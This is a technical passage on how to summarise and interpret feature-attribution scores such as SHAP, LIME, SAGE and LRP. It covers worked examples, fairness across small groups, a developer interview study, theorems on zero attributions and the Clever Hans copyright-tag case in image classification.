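Features that tie in the usual ranking can affect the output in very different ways. Suppose a model has three independent yes/no features. The common feature is present in half of cases and adds 0.4 to the output. The rare feature is present in a tenth of cases and adds 1.11. The reversing feature is present in half of cases, and its effect depends on a partner feature that is also present in half. It adds 0.8 when the partner is present and subtracts 0.8 when the partner is absent.

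The two-cluster formula from the previous section gives the common feature a score of +0.20 when present and −0.20 when absent, and the rare feature +1.00 when present and −0.11 when absent. The reversing feature can score +0.20 or −0.20 whether it is present or absent, depending on the partner.

| | Common | Rare | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
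| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Smallest score | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Largest score | +0.20 | +1.00 | +0.20 |
| Share positive | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The mean is zero in every column because the explained cases are also the background. The mean absolute value is the first row that could rank the features, but it gives a three-way tie. For the rare feature, it combines a large effect on a few cases with a small score for the rest. Half of the rare feature's 0.20 comes from the cases that lack it, since 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.10.

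The standard deviation breaks the tie in favour of the rare feature because squaring gives more weight to large scores. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value as the two most common global measures. When the mean is zero, the mean squared value is the square of the standard deviation, so it also ranks the rare feature first, while the mean absolute value leaves the features tied. However, the same standard deviation can come from a few large scores or many moderate ones.

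The extremes show this, and they also show that the rare feature pushes predictions up much further than down. But each extreme may come from a single example, and a typing error can produce one as easily as a real case can. The share of positive scores ignores size, so outliers don't distort it, but it is easy to misread. A share of 10% could suggest that the rare feature usually lowers the output, when in fact it never does and the other 90% of cases don't have it.

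The common and reversing features agree in every row, because their two sets of scores are identical.

The typical range is 1.11 for the rare feature and 0.40 for the other two. If the rare feature were instead present in 4% of cases with an effect of 2.60, its scores would be +2.50 and −0.10, and its mean absolute value would still be 0.20. Its typical range would be zero, because 96% of cases would have the same score and both percentiles would fall among them. The feature would drop from first place to last even though its effect had more than doubled. The cut at 5% protects the ranking against outliers, but it also removes any group that makes up less than 5% of cases.

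### Small groups and fairness

Okeson and colleagues warn that an average over everyone can hide a model's harmful behaviour towards one group, such as older patients or patients with a particular existing condition. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from a statistic about the whole population. Developers often use interpretability tools to check whether a model is fair, and a summary that can hide harm to small groups is a poor default for this.

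The other three summaries only partly solve the problem. None of them takes group membership into account, and the study does not report separate scores by race, sex or age. A wide range can lead a developer to unusual examples, but the developer then has to find out who those people are. Averaging within groups is more direct. If everyone with the rare feature belongs to one group, and that group makes up a tenth of the cases, the feature's mean absolute value within the group is 1.00, while the other two features stay at 0.20. A feature that ties with the others across the population is therefore five times as large as they are within this group.

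### How seven developers used the rankings

Seven of the ten developers came back for a second interview of about an hour. The three who worked most with medical data saw the NHANES model, and the other four saw the Adult model. Each developer began with a notebook containing the usual ranking, a plot of how every feature's scores were distributed, and a dependence plot for every feature. They said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered again after seeing a second notebook that added the three other rankings.

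Five of the seven developers looked for features whose rank changed and tried to work out why. One, working with the Adult model, noticed that capital gain ranked high by average but low by top-three frequency, and explained this by high variance and outliers. That may be right, but the rare feature in the example above produces the same pattern without any outliers. Another developer investigated diastolic blood pressure after seeing its top-three frequency and found a group of patients with implausible readings below 20, which the developer suspected were missing or mistyped values.

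Three developers looked for agreement instead and gained confidence in features, such as age, that ranked high in all four rankings. Two of them described trying to "flatten" the rankings back into one list. Flattening is a reasonable way to find features that matter by any measure, but it discards capital gain and capital loss, the features for which the extra rankings added information.

The developers became less certain about what the models had learned, and one no longer knew "which one to trust". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect, because earlier research had found that even experienced developers trust such tools too much. But they did not check whether the developers' answers became more accurate, and lower confidence helps only if the earlier confidence was misplaced. The developers all saw the notebooks in the same order, and they generally followed the suggested uses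 printed beside each ranking. The study had only seven participants and two datasets, so it shows some ways developers use several rankings, but not how often doing so helps.

The first notebook included plots of the distributions, but most participants gave simple answers based on the top three to five features. Adding a few numbers drew their attention to patterns that were already in the plots, which is encouraging for anyone who writes such reports. The main complaint was time, and one developer said that people in industry might skip the additional rankings when busy.

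### Averaging LIME scores over words

The choice of summary can matter even more for text, where most words are absent from most documents. The LIME paper includes a formula for a word's global importance, which Ribeiro and his co-authors used to pick a few representative explanations to show a user. If $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in document $i$, the formula is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

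van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested whether this formula finds the words a model relies on. They suspected that common words such as "the" would rank high by collecting small scores from many documents. Their project, called GALE, compares the formula with two alternatives. One divides the sum of absolute scores by the number of documents in which the word has a score. The other multiplies the LIME formula by a weight between 0 and 1:

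$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy of the word's importance across the predicted classes. It is high if the importance is spread evenly over many classes and zero if it all falls in one. This version is called homogeneity-weighted importance.

Three invented words from a set of film reviews show how the formulas differ.

| Word | Where it appears | Score in each review | LIME formula | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
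|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 900 reviews, half in each class | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "awful" | 10 reviews, all negative | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| A misspelt word | 1 review, negative | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 |

The LIME formula puts "the" first and the average puts the misspelt word first. Only the weighted version puts "awful" at the top.

van der Linden and colleagues ran their test on two models. One was a recurrent network that classified sentences as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. Its dataset has 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The other was a convolutional network that sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, which has about 20,000 posts, into 20 topics with an accuracy of about 0.75. For each formula, the researchers ranked all words, then deleted words from every test document in that order and recorded how far the probability of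 the predicted class fell. They deleted up to 20 words per sentence and up to 50 per post. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly. For comparison, they also deleted words at random, averaging five runs.

The LIME formula did only slightly better than random deletion on both tasks, and no better for the first few words removed, which should matter most. Both alternatives did clearly better. The plain average was slightly ahead on sentiment, and the weighted version was ahead by a wider margin on newsgroups. A likely reason is that LIME explains only the predicted class. A word like "goalie" may matter a lot in posts about hockey and hardly at all elsewhere, so the other posts lower its average. The published results are curves without a table of values, so the gaps are hard to quantify.

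This result also counts against the usual ranking, by mean absolute attribution over the whole dataset, because the LIME formula puts words in the same order. The formula takes the square root of each word's total, while the mean divides each total by the same number of documents, and neither step changes the order. The result may not carry over to tabular data, where every example has a value for every feature, but it is a good reason not to average word scores this way.

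The test also favored the plain average. It removed the highest-ranked words *present in each document*, so a word that occurs once was deleted only from the one document where it had a high score. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) instead deletes only the words on a short global list and leaves documents containing none of them unchanged. A list of ten words that each occur once can then affect at most ten documents.

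They work with Anchors, an explainer that marks a word as an anchor if the prediction very probably stays the same when that word is kept and others are randomly replaced. They describe the same two failures. Sums favour frequent words that have no influence, and averages favour words seen once. Homogeneity weighting helps little because a word is usually an anchor for only one class, so most weights end up nearly equal.

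Their alternative assumes that a share $\alpha$ of anchors are genuine and that the rest are ordinary words marked by mistake. If a word makes up a share $a$ of all anchors and a share $b$ of all other word occurrences, its estimated importance is

$$q = \frac{a}{\alpha} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and "the" makes up 2.5% of anchors and 5% of the other occurrences. Its importance is 0.025/0.5 − 0.05 = 0, which is what a word marked only by mistake should get. A word that makes up 1% of anchors and 0.1% of the other occurrences gets 0.019. A word seen once makes up a tiny share of the anchors, so it stays near the bottom. Mor and colleagues illustrated the method with a spam detector for Amazon toy reviews. This formula and a faster search gave them a better list in a few seconds than sums or averages gave in ten minutes. The analyst still has to choose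 $\alpha$.

### Measuring predictive power with SAGE

None of the summaries so far uses the correct answers. SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, does. Covert and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features $S$ as the loss, or average error, that the model avoids by having them:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

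Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction and $f_S$ is its prediction with only the features in $S$ available. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to this quantity, so a feature's value is the average reduction in loss from adding it to subsets of the other features. The values add up to the model's total reduction in loss compared with always predicting its average.

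In a simple example, two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct output is $x_1$, but a badly trained model outputs $x_1 + x_2$. Each feature's SHAP value equals the feature itself, so both have a mean absolute attribution of 1 and rank equally. SAGE, with squared error as the loss, does not rank them equally.

| Features available | Prediction | Average squared error | Predictive power |
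|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

Adding $x_1$ raises the predictive power by 1 and adding $x_2$ lowers it by 1, whichever joins first, so their SAGE values are +1 and −1. These cancel, and the model as a whole predicts no better than a constant. SAGE measures how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy, whereas mean absolute attribution measures how much it moves the output. SAGE is therefore the better guide for deciding what data to collect or which faulty column to repair.

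SAGE also separates the three features that tied at 0.20. If the model is correct on average and the loss is squared error, their SAGE values are 0.04 for the common feature, 0.11 for the rare one and 0.08 for the reversing one. The reversing feature gets twice as much as the common one, although their SHAP values have the same distribution, because its SHAP values tend to rise and fall with its partner's. SAGE divides this shared variation between the two features, while summarising each feature separately leaves it out. A reader still cannot tell from the 0.08 that the effect reverses.

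To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues drew thousands of random feature subsets on each of five datasets, retrained a model on every subset and checked whether the subset's total importance predicted the model's performance. The correlation for SAGE was 0.99 on a bank marketing dataset, 0.98 on bicycle demand, 0.96 on credit quality, 0.86 on breast cancer subtypes and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. SAGE was the best or close to the best on all five, but permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and measure the loss of accuracy, came within 0.004 of it on each and were marginally ahead on credit quality. Removing one feature and retraining did far worse on the larger datasets, with a correlation of −0.45 on the digits, because other features can make up for the missing one. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP, so the case for choosing SAGE over averaged SHAP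 values has to rest on what SAGE measures.

In another test, the researchers corrupted a single column of the bank data, for instance by shifting every month value by one or recording call durations in a different unit. The corrupted feature's SAGE value was visibly different from its value on clean data. SAGE is therefore useful for monitoring a deployed model if the correct outcomes become known.

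SAGE also has limits. It needs labelled data, and the practical version uses marginal filling, so if a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, race may get an importance of zero. Because SAGE is an average, a feature that reduces the loss by 0.1 for 90% of people and increases it by 0.5 for the other 10% still gets a positive value of 0.04. A SAGE value is the mean of SHAP values computed on each example's loss, so an analyst can average those within groups instead. But Covert and colleagues found that computing them for each example took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many model evaluations as estimating SAGE directly.

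### How to report scores that vary widely

A feature whose scores vary widely needs several summary numbers, which can be interpreted only if the reference point is stated. In a simulation by Koenen and Wright, two features have the same effect and the same spread, but one has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of 2. If the model has learned the relationship exactly, scores measured from the feature means give both features a mean absolute attribution of about 0.80. When scores are measured from zero instead, the second feature's value is about 2.02, so it appears two and a half times as important as the first. A report should therefore state the explainer and the background data first.

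Quantiles can replace the single average. The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles fit on one line per feature and show skew. For the rare feature, the first four are −0.11 and the last is +1.00. Percentiles can miss a small group entirely, as the 4% example showed, so a report should also give the minimum, the maximum and the number of examples. Extremes tend to grow with the size of the dataset, so they are not comparable between datasets of different sizes.

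The share of positive scores shows whether a feature pushes most predictions the same way. It depends heavily on the background, and for a yes/no feature that always has the same effect, it only reflects how common the feature is. It also counts a score of 0.001 the same as a score of 1. With an explainer that samples at random, scores near zero can change sign between runs, so the analyst should count scores with a magnitude below a set threshold as neither positive nor negative.

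Splitting the scores by the feature's own value, as a dependence plot does, distinguishes the common feature from the reversing one. For a numerical feature, the analyst must bin the values, and a steep effect inside a wide bin can look like an interaction. Estimation noise also adds spread, which the analyst can measure by explaining the same example repeatedly.

Splitting again, this time by subgroup, can then locate the cause. If the groups are defined by the partner feature, each value of the reversing feature has a single score within each group. The analyst can choose the groups in advance, as a fairness check requires, or let a regional method search for them. Even ten yes/no features form 45 pairs with four cells each. Some cells will hold few examples, and a few will look unusual by chance. A group's scores can also differ only because its members have different feature values. Recomputing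 the scores with the group's own background helps distinguish this from a real difference in how the model treats the group.

When there are too many plots to inspect, a test for more than one peak can flag features for closer study. Hartigan's dip test, a standard choice, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. On raw scores, it will flag most yes/no features. Koenen and Wright expect two strong peaks for the yes/no input in their simulation, even though it has no interactions. The test is more informative among examples that share a feature value, where the common feature has one spike and the reversing feature has two. It can miss a cluster that holds only 1% of the examples, and it would miss the reversal in the previous section's small model, where the scores are evenly spread.

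Finally, each summary needs an interval. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the explained examples, with replacement, and recomputes the summary. After perhaps a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 200 examples, the mean absolute value of the rare feature has an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.24. The common feature's interval has zero width however few examples there are, because every absolute score is exactly 0.20. This interval understates the uncertainty, because a different background sample would change the scores.

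*$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists background samples, fitted models and the explained examples as sources of variation in such summaries. It proposes a table of standard errors and confidence intervals from a regression on the model's output. The table is compact, but a regression without interaction terms would give the reversing feature a coefficient of zero.

Taking absolute values can also make a feature with no effect look slightly but reliably important. Suppose estimation errors give such a feature scores that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Once the signs are removed, the errors cannot cancel, so the mean absolute attribution is about 0.04, and with enough examples a bootstrap gives a narrow interval around 0.04 that excludes zero. Whitehouse and colleagues study the related problem of estimating importance in the process that generated the data, where the errors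 come from the fitted model. They show that averaging the model's scores leaves a bias that makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid unless the model learns unrealistically fast. They derive corrections for both the mean squared and mean absolute values, though for the latter they also have to smooth out the sharp corner at zero.

A bootstrap over examples describes one trained model, so it leaves out the uncertainty of the model itself. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) makes the same point about inference from per-example Shapley values in general. To draw conclusions about borrowers or patients, an analyst would have to retrain the model on each resample and explain it again, possibly hundreds of times.

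## A feature with an average score of zero that the model still uses

Analysts often drop the features at the bottom of a ranking. A signed mean of zero doesn't justify dropping a feature, as the sign-flip example showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that even a mean absolute attribution of zero isn't enough, although it is a much stricter condition that requires a score of zero for every example. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane, and points with the same value of feature 2 can have different outputs depending on feature 1. Yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is exactly zero everywhere on the ring.

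### How the scores cancel

The same thing can happen with four data points. Suppose a clinic's model predicts a patient's risk from two features: whether the patient takes a certain drug, and whether their dose has gone down (−1), stayed the same (0) or gone up (+1) since the last visit. Two of the clinic's four patients take the drug, one with a lower dose and one with a higher dose. The other two don't take it, so their dose change is 0. The model gives these outputs, including for combinations of features that none of the four patients has.

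| | Lower dose | Same dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | +1 (one patient) | 0 (nobody) | −1 (one patient) |
| Doesn't take it | −3 (nobody) | 0 (two patients) | +3 (nobody) |

The model uses the dose change. The two patients on the drug differ only in their dose change, yet the model outputs +1 for one and −1 for the other.

The SHAP value of the dose change for the patient with the lower dose comes from four averages. With neither feature available, the average output is 0. With only the dose change, interventional SHAP fills in drug status from all four patients, half of whom take the drug, so the average is half of +1 plus half of −3, or −1. With only drug status, it fills in the dose change from all four patients and gets 0. With both features, the output is +1. Adding the dose change shifts the average by −1 if it is added first and by +1 if it is added second,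 so its SHAP value, the mean of these two changes, is 0.

For the patient with the higher dose, the signs are reversed and the score is again 0. For the two patients who don't take the drug, every average is 0. So the dose change has a mean absolute attribution of zero, and all the attribution goes to drug status, which gets +1 for one patient on the drug and −1 for the other, even though their drug status is the same.

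The cancellation comes from the −3 and +3, the model's outputs for people who don't take the drug but whose dose has changed. No such people exist, so nobody would notice these outputs in normal use. Conditional filling doesn't use them and scores the dose change at +1 and −1, but it has the problems described earlier.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their ring function with a linear program, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid, treated the output in each cell as an unknown, and required the score of feature 1 to be zero in every cell that contains data. They could then maximize the difference in output between two cells with the same value of feature 2. They also found solutions on a 3×3 grid with data in only four cells, but none remained when they required zero scores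 in the empty cells too.

### Why zero scores everywhere are enough

That last result is an instance of their main theorem. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data. The extended distribution $\mu^*$ gives each feature the same distribution as before but makes the features independent. Its support, the extended support, contains every combination of values that occur separately. In the clinic, this is all six cells of the table. The theorem is

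$$\phi_i(x) = 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in \text{supp}(\mu^*) \iff f \text{ does not depend on } x_i \text{ on } \text{supp}(\mu^*).$$

The real data are part of the extended support, so in this case an analyst can drop feature $i$ without changing any real prediction.

With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Write $g_1(x_1)$ for the average output with only feature 1 available, $g_2(x_2)$ for the average with only feature 2, and $c$ for the overall average. Then

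$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[g_1(x_1) - c + f(x_1,x_2) - g_2(x_2)\bigr].$$

If this is zero everywhere, any two values $a$ and $b$ of feature 1 satisfy

$$f(a,x_2) - f(b,x_2) = -\bigl(g_1(a) - g_1(b)\bigr)$$

for every $x_2$. Averaging the left side over $x_2$ gives $g_1(a) - g_1(b)$, which therefore equals its own negative and must be zero. So $f(a,x_2) = f(b,x_2)$ for every $x_2$. The averaging step uses every combination, including those that never occur. In the clinic, the equation holds for people who take the drug and fails for those who don't, so the argument breaks down.

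For more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the SHAP value into $A_if - B_if$, where $A_if$ is the weighted average of the terms with feature $i$ available and $B_if$ the average of those without it. $B_if$ cannot depend on feature $i$, so if every score is zero, $A_if$ equals $B_if$ and cannot depend on it either. They then prove that $A_i$ is invertible and that it maps functions that don't depend on feature $i$ to functions that also don't, so $f$ itself doesn't depend on the feature. Invertibility is hard to prove because the averaging operations inside $A_i$ can give different results in a different order. A theorem about Lie algebras, which describe how far operations are from commuting, provides coordinates in which all of these operations are upper triangular matrices. One term of $A_i$ is the model with all its features available, which leaves $f$ unchanged. This keeps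 the diagonal of $A_i$ positive, so $A_i$ is invertible.

### Shuffling the columns

The fix is to shuffle each column of the data independently, run the explainer on the shuffled rows, and average the absolute scores. This requires no change to the SHAP software. Shuffling keeps each feature's values but removes the dependence between features, so the rows behave like a sample from $\mu^*$. In a large dataset with the clinic's proportions, a quarter of the shuffled rows would have a dose change without the drug. The dose change scores −2 or +2 in those rows and 0 in the rest, so its mean absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.5, equal to that of drug status.

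Real averages are rarely exactly zero, so there is also an approximate version. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that feature $i$ has a mean absolute attribution of at most $\varepsilon$, with $\mu^*$ supplying both the explained examples and the background. Then some function $g$ that doesn't use feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu^*}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon.$$

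This is a weak guarantee for models with many features. A constant prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. With ten features, the bound is tighter than that only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0025, and with thirty features only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003. The bound also applies only to the average error over shuffled rows. In the clinic, half of those rows describe possible patients, but with dozens of correlated features almost none might, so the error on real examples could be much larger than the average.

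Most people use KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values with a weighted regression on a sample of feature subsets. The bound for KernelSHAP is $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how far its scores on this dataset are from the ones it would approach with unlimited data. The bound doesn't require those scores to be close to the true SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that found $\eta$ to be small in theory and in practice.

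### Do trained models behave this way?

All the counterexamples come from the linear program, which could set the outputs in empty cells to whatever values made the scores cancel. Training fits a model to real examples, and its outputs elsewhere are a by-product. In the clinic example, cancellation requires those outputs to be three times as large as the real ones, with the opposite sign. A trained model's scores are therefore very unlikely to cancel exactly across a whole dataset.

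Partial cancellation is more plausible than complete cancellation, and it matters because analysts drop features with small scores as well as zero scores. The tests of GADGET showed that a neural network's outputs in regions without data can distort an analysis when features are strongly correlated. Someone could also create the cancellation on purpose. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, used outputs in regions without data to make an unfair model look fair.

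The harm also depends on how people use the rankings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent scientific papers that rely on mean absolute SHAP values, in fields from medicine to polymer design. Most focus on the top features, such as the top 4 of 32 in a study of wastewater treatment, and researchers seem cautious about discarding the rest outright. They would still not study a feature with a misleadingly low score as closely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better methods for deciding which features to drop. An obvious check is to retrain the model without the feature and see whether it gets worse.

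Shuffling also has a drawback, because it computes attributions for inputs that cannot occur. Suppose the clinic's model predicted 0 for every patient on the drug and kept its other outputs, including the −3 and +3. It would then predict 0 for every real patient, so the clinic could drop the dose change without changing any of their predictions. The usual mean absolute attribution of the dose change would be 0.375, which is already misleading, and shuffling would double it to 0.75. By the theorem, a low score on shuffled data can justify dropping a feature, but a high score doesn't imply that any real prediction depends on it. Shuffled scores are therefore a poor way to describe how the model treats actual patients.

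### Large scores for irrelevant features

The opposite failure can occur even if every combination of values is possible. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, analyse a decision tree with four yes/no features. It works like a warning light that comes on if a machine is running and exactly one of its three sensors has tripped. All sixteen combinations are equally common. In the case they explain, the machine is running and no sensor has tripped, so the light is off (output 0).

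They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The only such set here is the three untripped sensors, which guarantee that the light is off whether or not the machine is running. The sensors are therefore relevant and the machine's state is irrelevant. But the machine's state has the largest SHAP value, at +0.172, compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

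Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. Across all inputs to all the functions, the figures are about 10% and 0.2%. Most of these functions don't resemble trained models, so the percentages don't transfer to practice, but the pattern clearly isn't limited to one unusual tree.

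A relevant feature can also score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. When $x_1$ is 0, it outputs 1.5 if $x_2$ is 1 and −0.5 if $x_2$ is 0. When both features are 1, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 0.25. In a larger tree with three features, the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5.

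Shuffling would make no difference here, because all the combinations of feature values already occur. The theorem about the extended support still holds, since it requires a score of zero for every input. In the two-feature model, $x_1$ scores +0.5 or −0.5 whenever $x_2$ is 0. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.25, so averaging absolute values recovers a feature that a single explanation missed.

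### Is it a flaw in SHAP?

The dispute is about what a score should measure. In the warning-light example, the light can come on only when the machine is running, so learning that it is running doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. A positive score correctly describes that effect. The score is relative to the whole population, while relevance depends only on what guarantees this particular output. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that the signs explain the result, because the machine's state plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it from 0. That is true while the sensors stay as they are, but a SHAP value also averages over cases in which the sensors have tripped.

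They have a stronger point about how researchers have described these scores. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), who wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. The formula guarantees this only for a feature that makes no difference to any of the averages in it. A reader who takes the sentence literally will wrongly expect the machine's state to score 0.

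Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the warning light, each sensor then scores 1/3 and the machine's state scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also work for categories that have no numerical order. However, they have no sign, and a set of values that determines the prediction in 99.9% of cases counts the same as no information at all. For complex models, the nuSHAP software checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on others.

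Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, scoring overlap from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. The score averaged 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.2 or lower on several larger datasets, and 0.0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result for the small datasets. The comparison shows that nuSHAP and SHAP often disagree, but it cannot show which is more useful.

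Defenders of SHAP have pointed to its use in leading journals and its tens of thousands of citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't show that a method is rigorous, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Reassessment seems justified for any conclusion that treats a score as proof that a feature did or didn't determine a prediction. Their examples do much less to undermine claims about which features move predictions away from the average.

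### What a score implies about small changes

Applicants and doctors often want to know what would happen if one value changed a little. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model with two continuous inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, which outputs $x_1$ whenever $x_1$ is at least 0.5. When both inputs are 1, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, and a small change in $x_2$ doesn't affect it. Yet the SHAP values at that point are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. They found a continuous model with the same scores, so the jumps in this model's output don't cause the mismatch.

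*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, two common properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature in a model that sums one-feature functions gets the score it would have in a model made of its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

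When there is only one feature, the difficulty follows from completeness alone. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is the single value 0. The score must then be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever values $f$ takes between 0 and 1. Here are four possible models.

| Output as the input goes from 0 to 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | +1 | Output rises |
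| Rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint, then falls to 1 | +1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then stays level | +1 | None |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 at the midpoint, then rises to 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Each model continues in the same direction just beyond 1. A score of +1 is compatible with all three effects. Near the input, the model in the last row behaves exactly like the one in the first row, but its score is zero because its output at the baseline is different.

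The theorem considers a user who sees the scores for one example and has to decide, say, whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases nearby. Any rule the user follows has some chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and some chance on the falling model where it does worst. Tossing a coin makes these two chances add up to 1, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all. The result requires an input that can vary continuously around the example, a baseline with some values outside that neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough for their outputs to vary freely between the two. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. Linear models aren't, so a user who knows the feature's value and the baseline can work out the slope from the score.

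Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew this kind of conclusion. In it, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. The scores alone cannot support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't prove it wrong.

Like the ring, this is a worst-case result, and a model that misleads the user may be unlike any that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance, and report that these methods can fail on random polynomial models and on eight standard tabular and image datasets. The theorem also assumes that the user sees only the scores for one example, and a dependence plot contains more information than that.

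They recommend running the model again with the feature changed. The gradient is enough for very small changes, but larger ones need several evaluations across the range of interest. An ICE curve for that example provides these. One feature takes few evaluations, but if an applicant could change income, debt and savings together, trying every combination of ten values for each would take a thousand.

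## An image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

Photographs suit the check that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, because a researcher can edit a picture and rerun the model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), with a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom or in the bottom left corner, and the classifier had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse.

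The classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique older than deep learning. The technique turns small patches of a picture into a long list of statistics, which a linear model scores for each kind of object. The researchers compared the classifier with a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. The two models had nearly equal average precision on horses (a measure of how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above those without), at 80.5% for the classifier and 81.6% for the network. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so the problem did not show in the test scores.

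When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it labelled the picture a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised a much larger share of horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

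Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic until a 1907 investigation found that he was reading the examiner's body language (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*).

### What an average heat map hides

Lapuschkin and his co-authors found the tag using heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by its attribution score. They computed the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output backwards through the layers as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' scores add up to the model's output, whereas SHAP scores add up to the output's difference from an average.

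Suppose a class has 100 horse pictures, 20 of them with a copyright tag, and the model outputs 1 for each picture. Here are invented relevance scores for three parts of the picture.

| Part of the picture | 80 pictures without a tag | 20 pictures with a tag | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and rider | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Background | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Tag's corner | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

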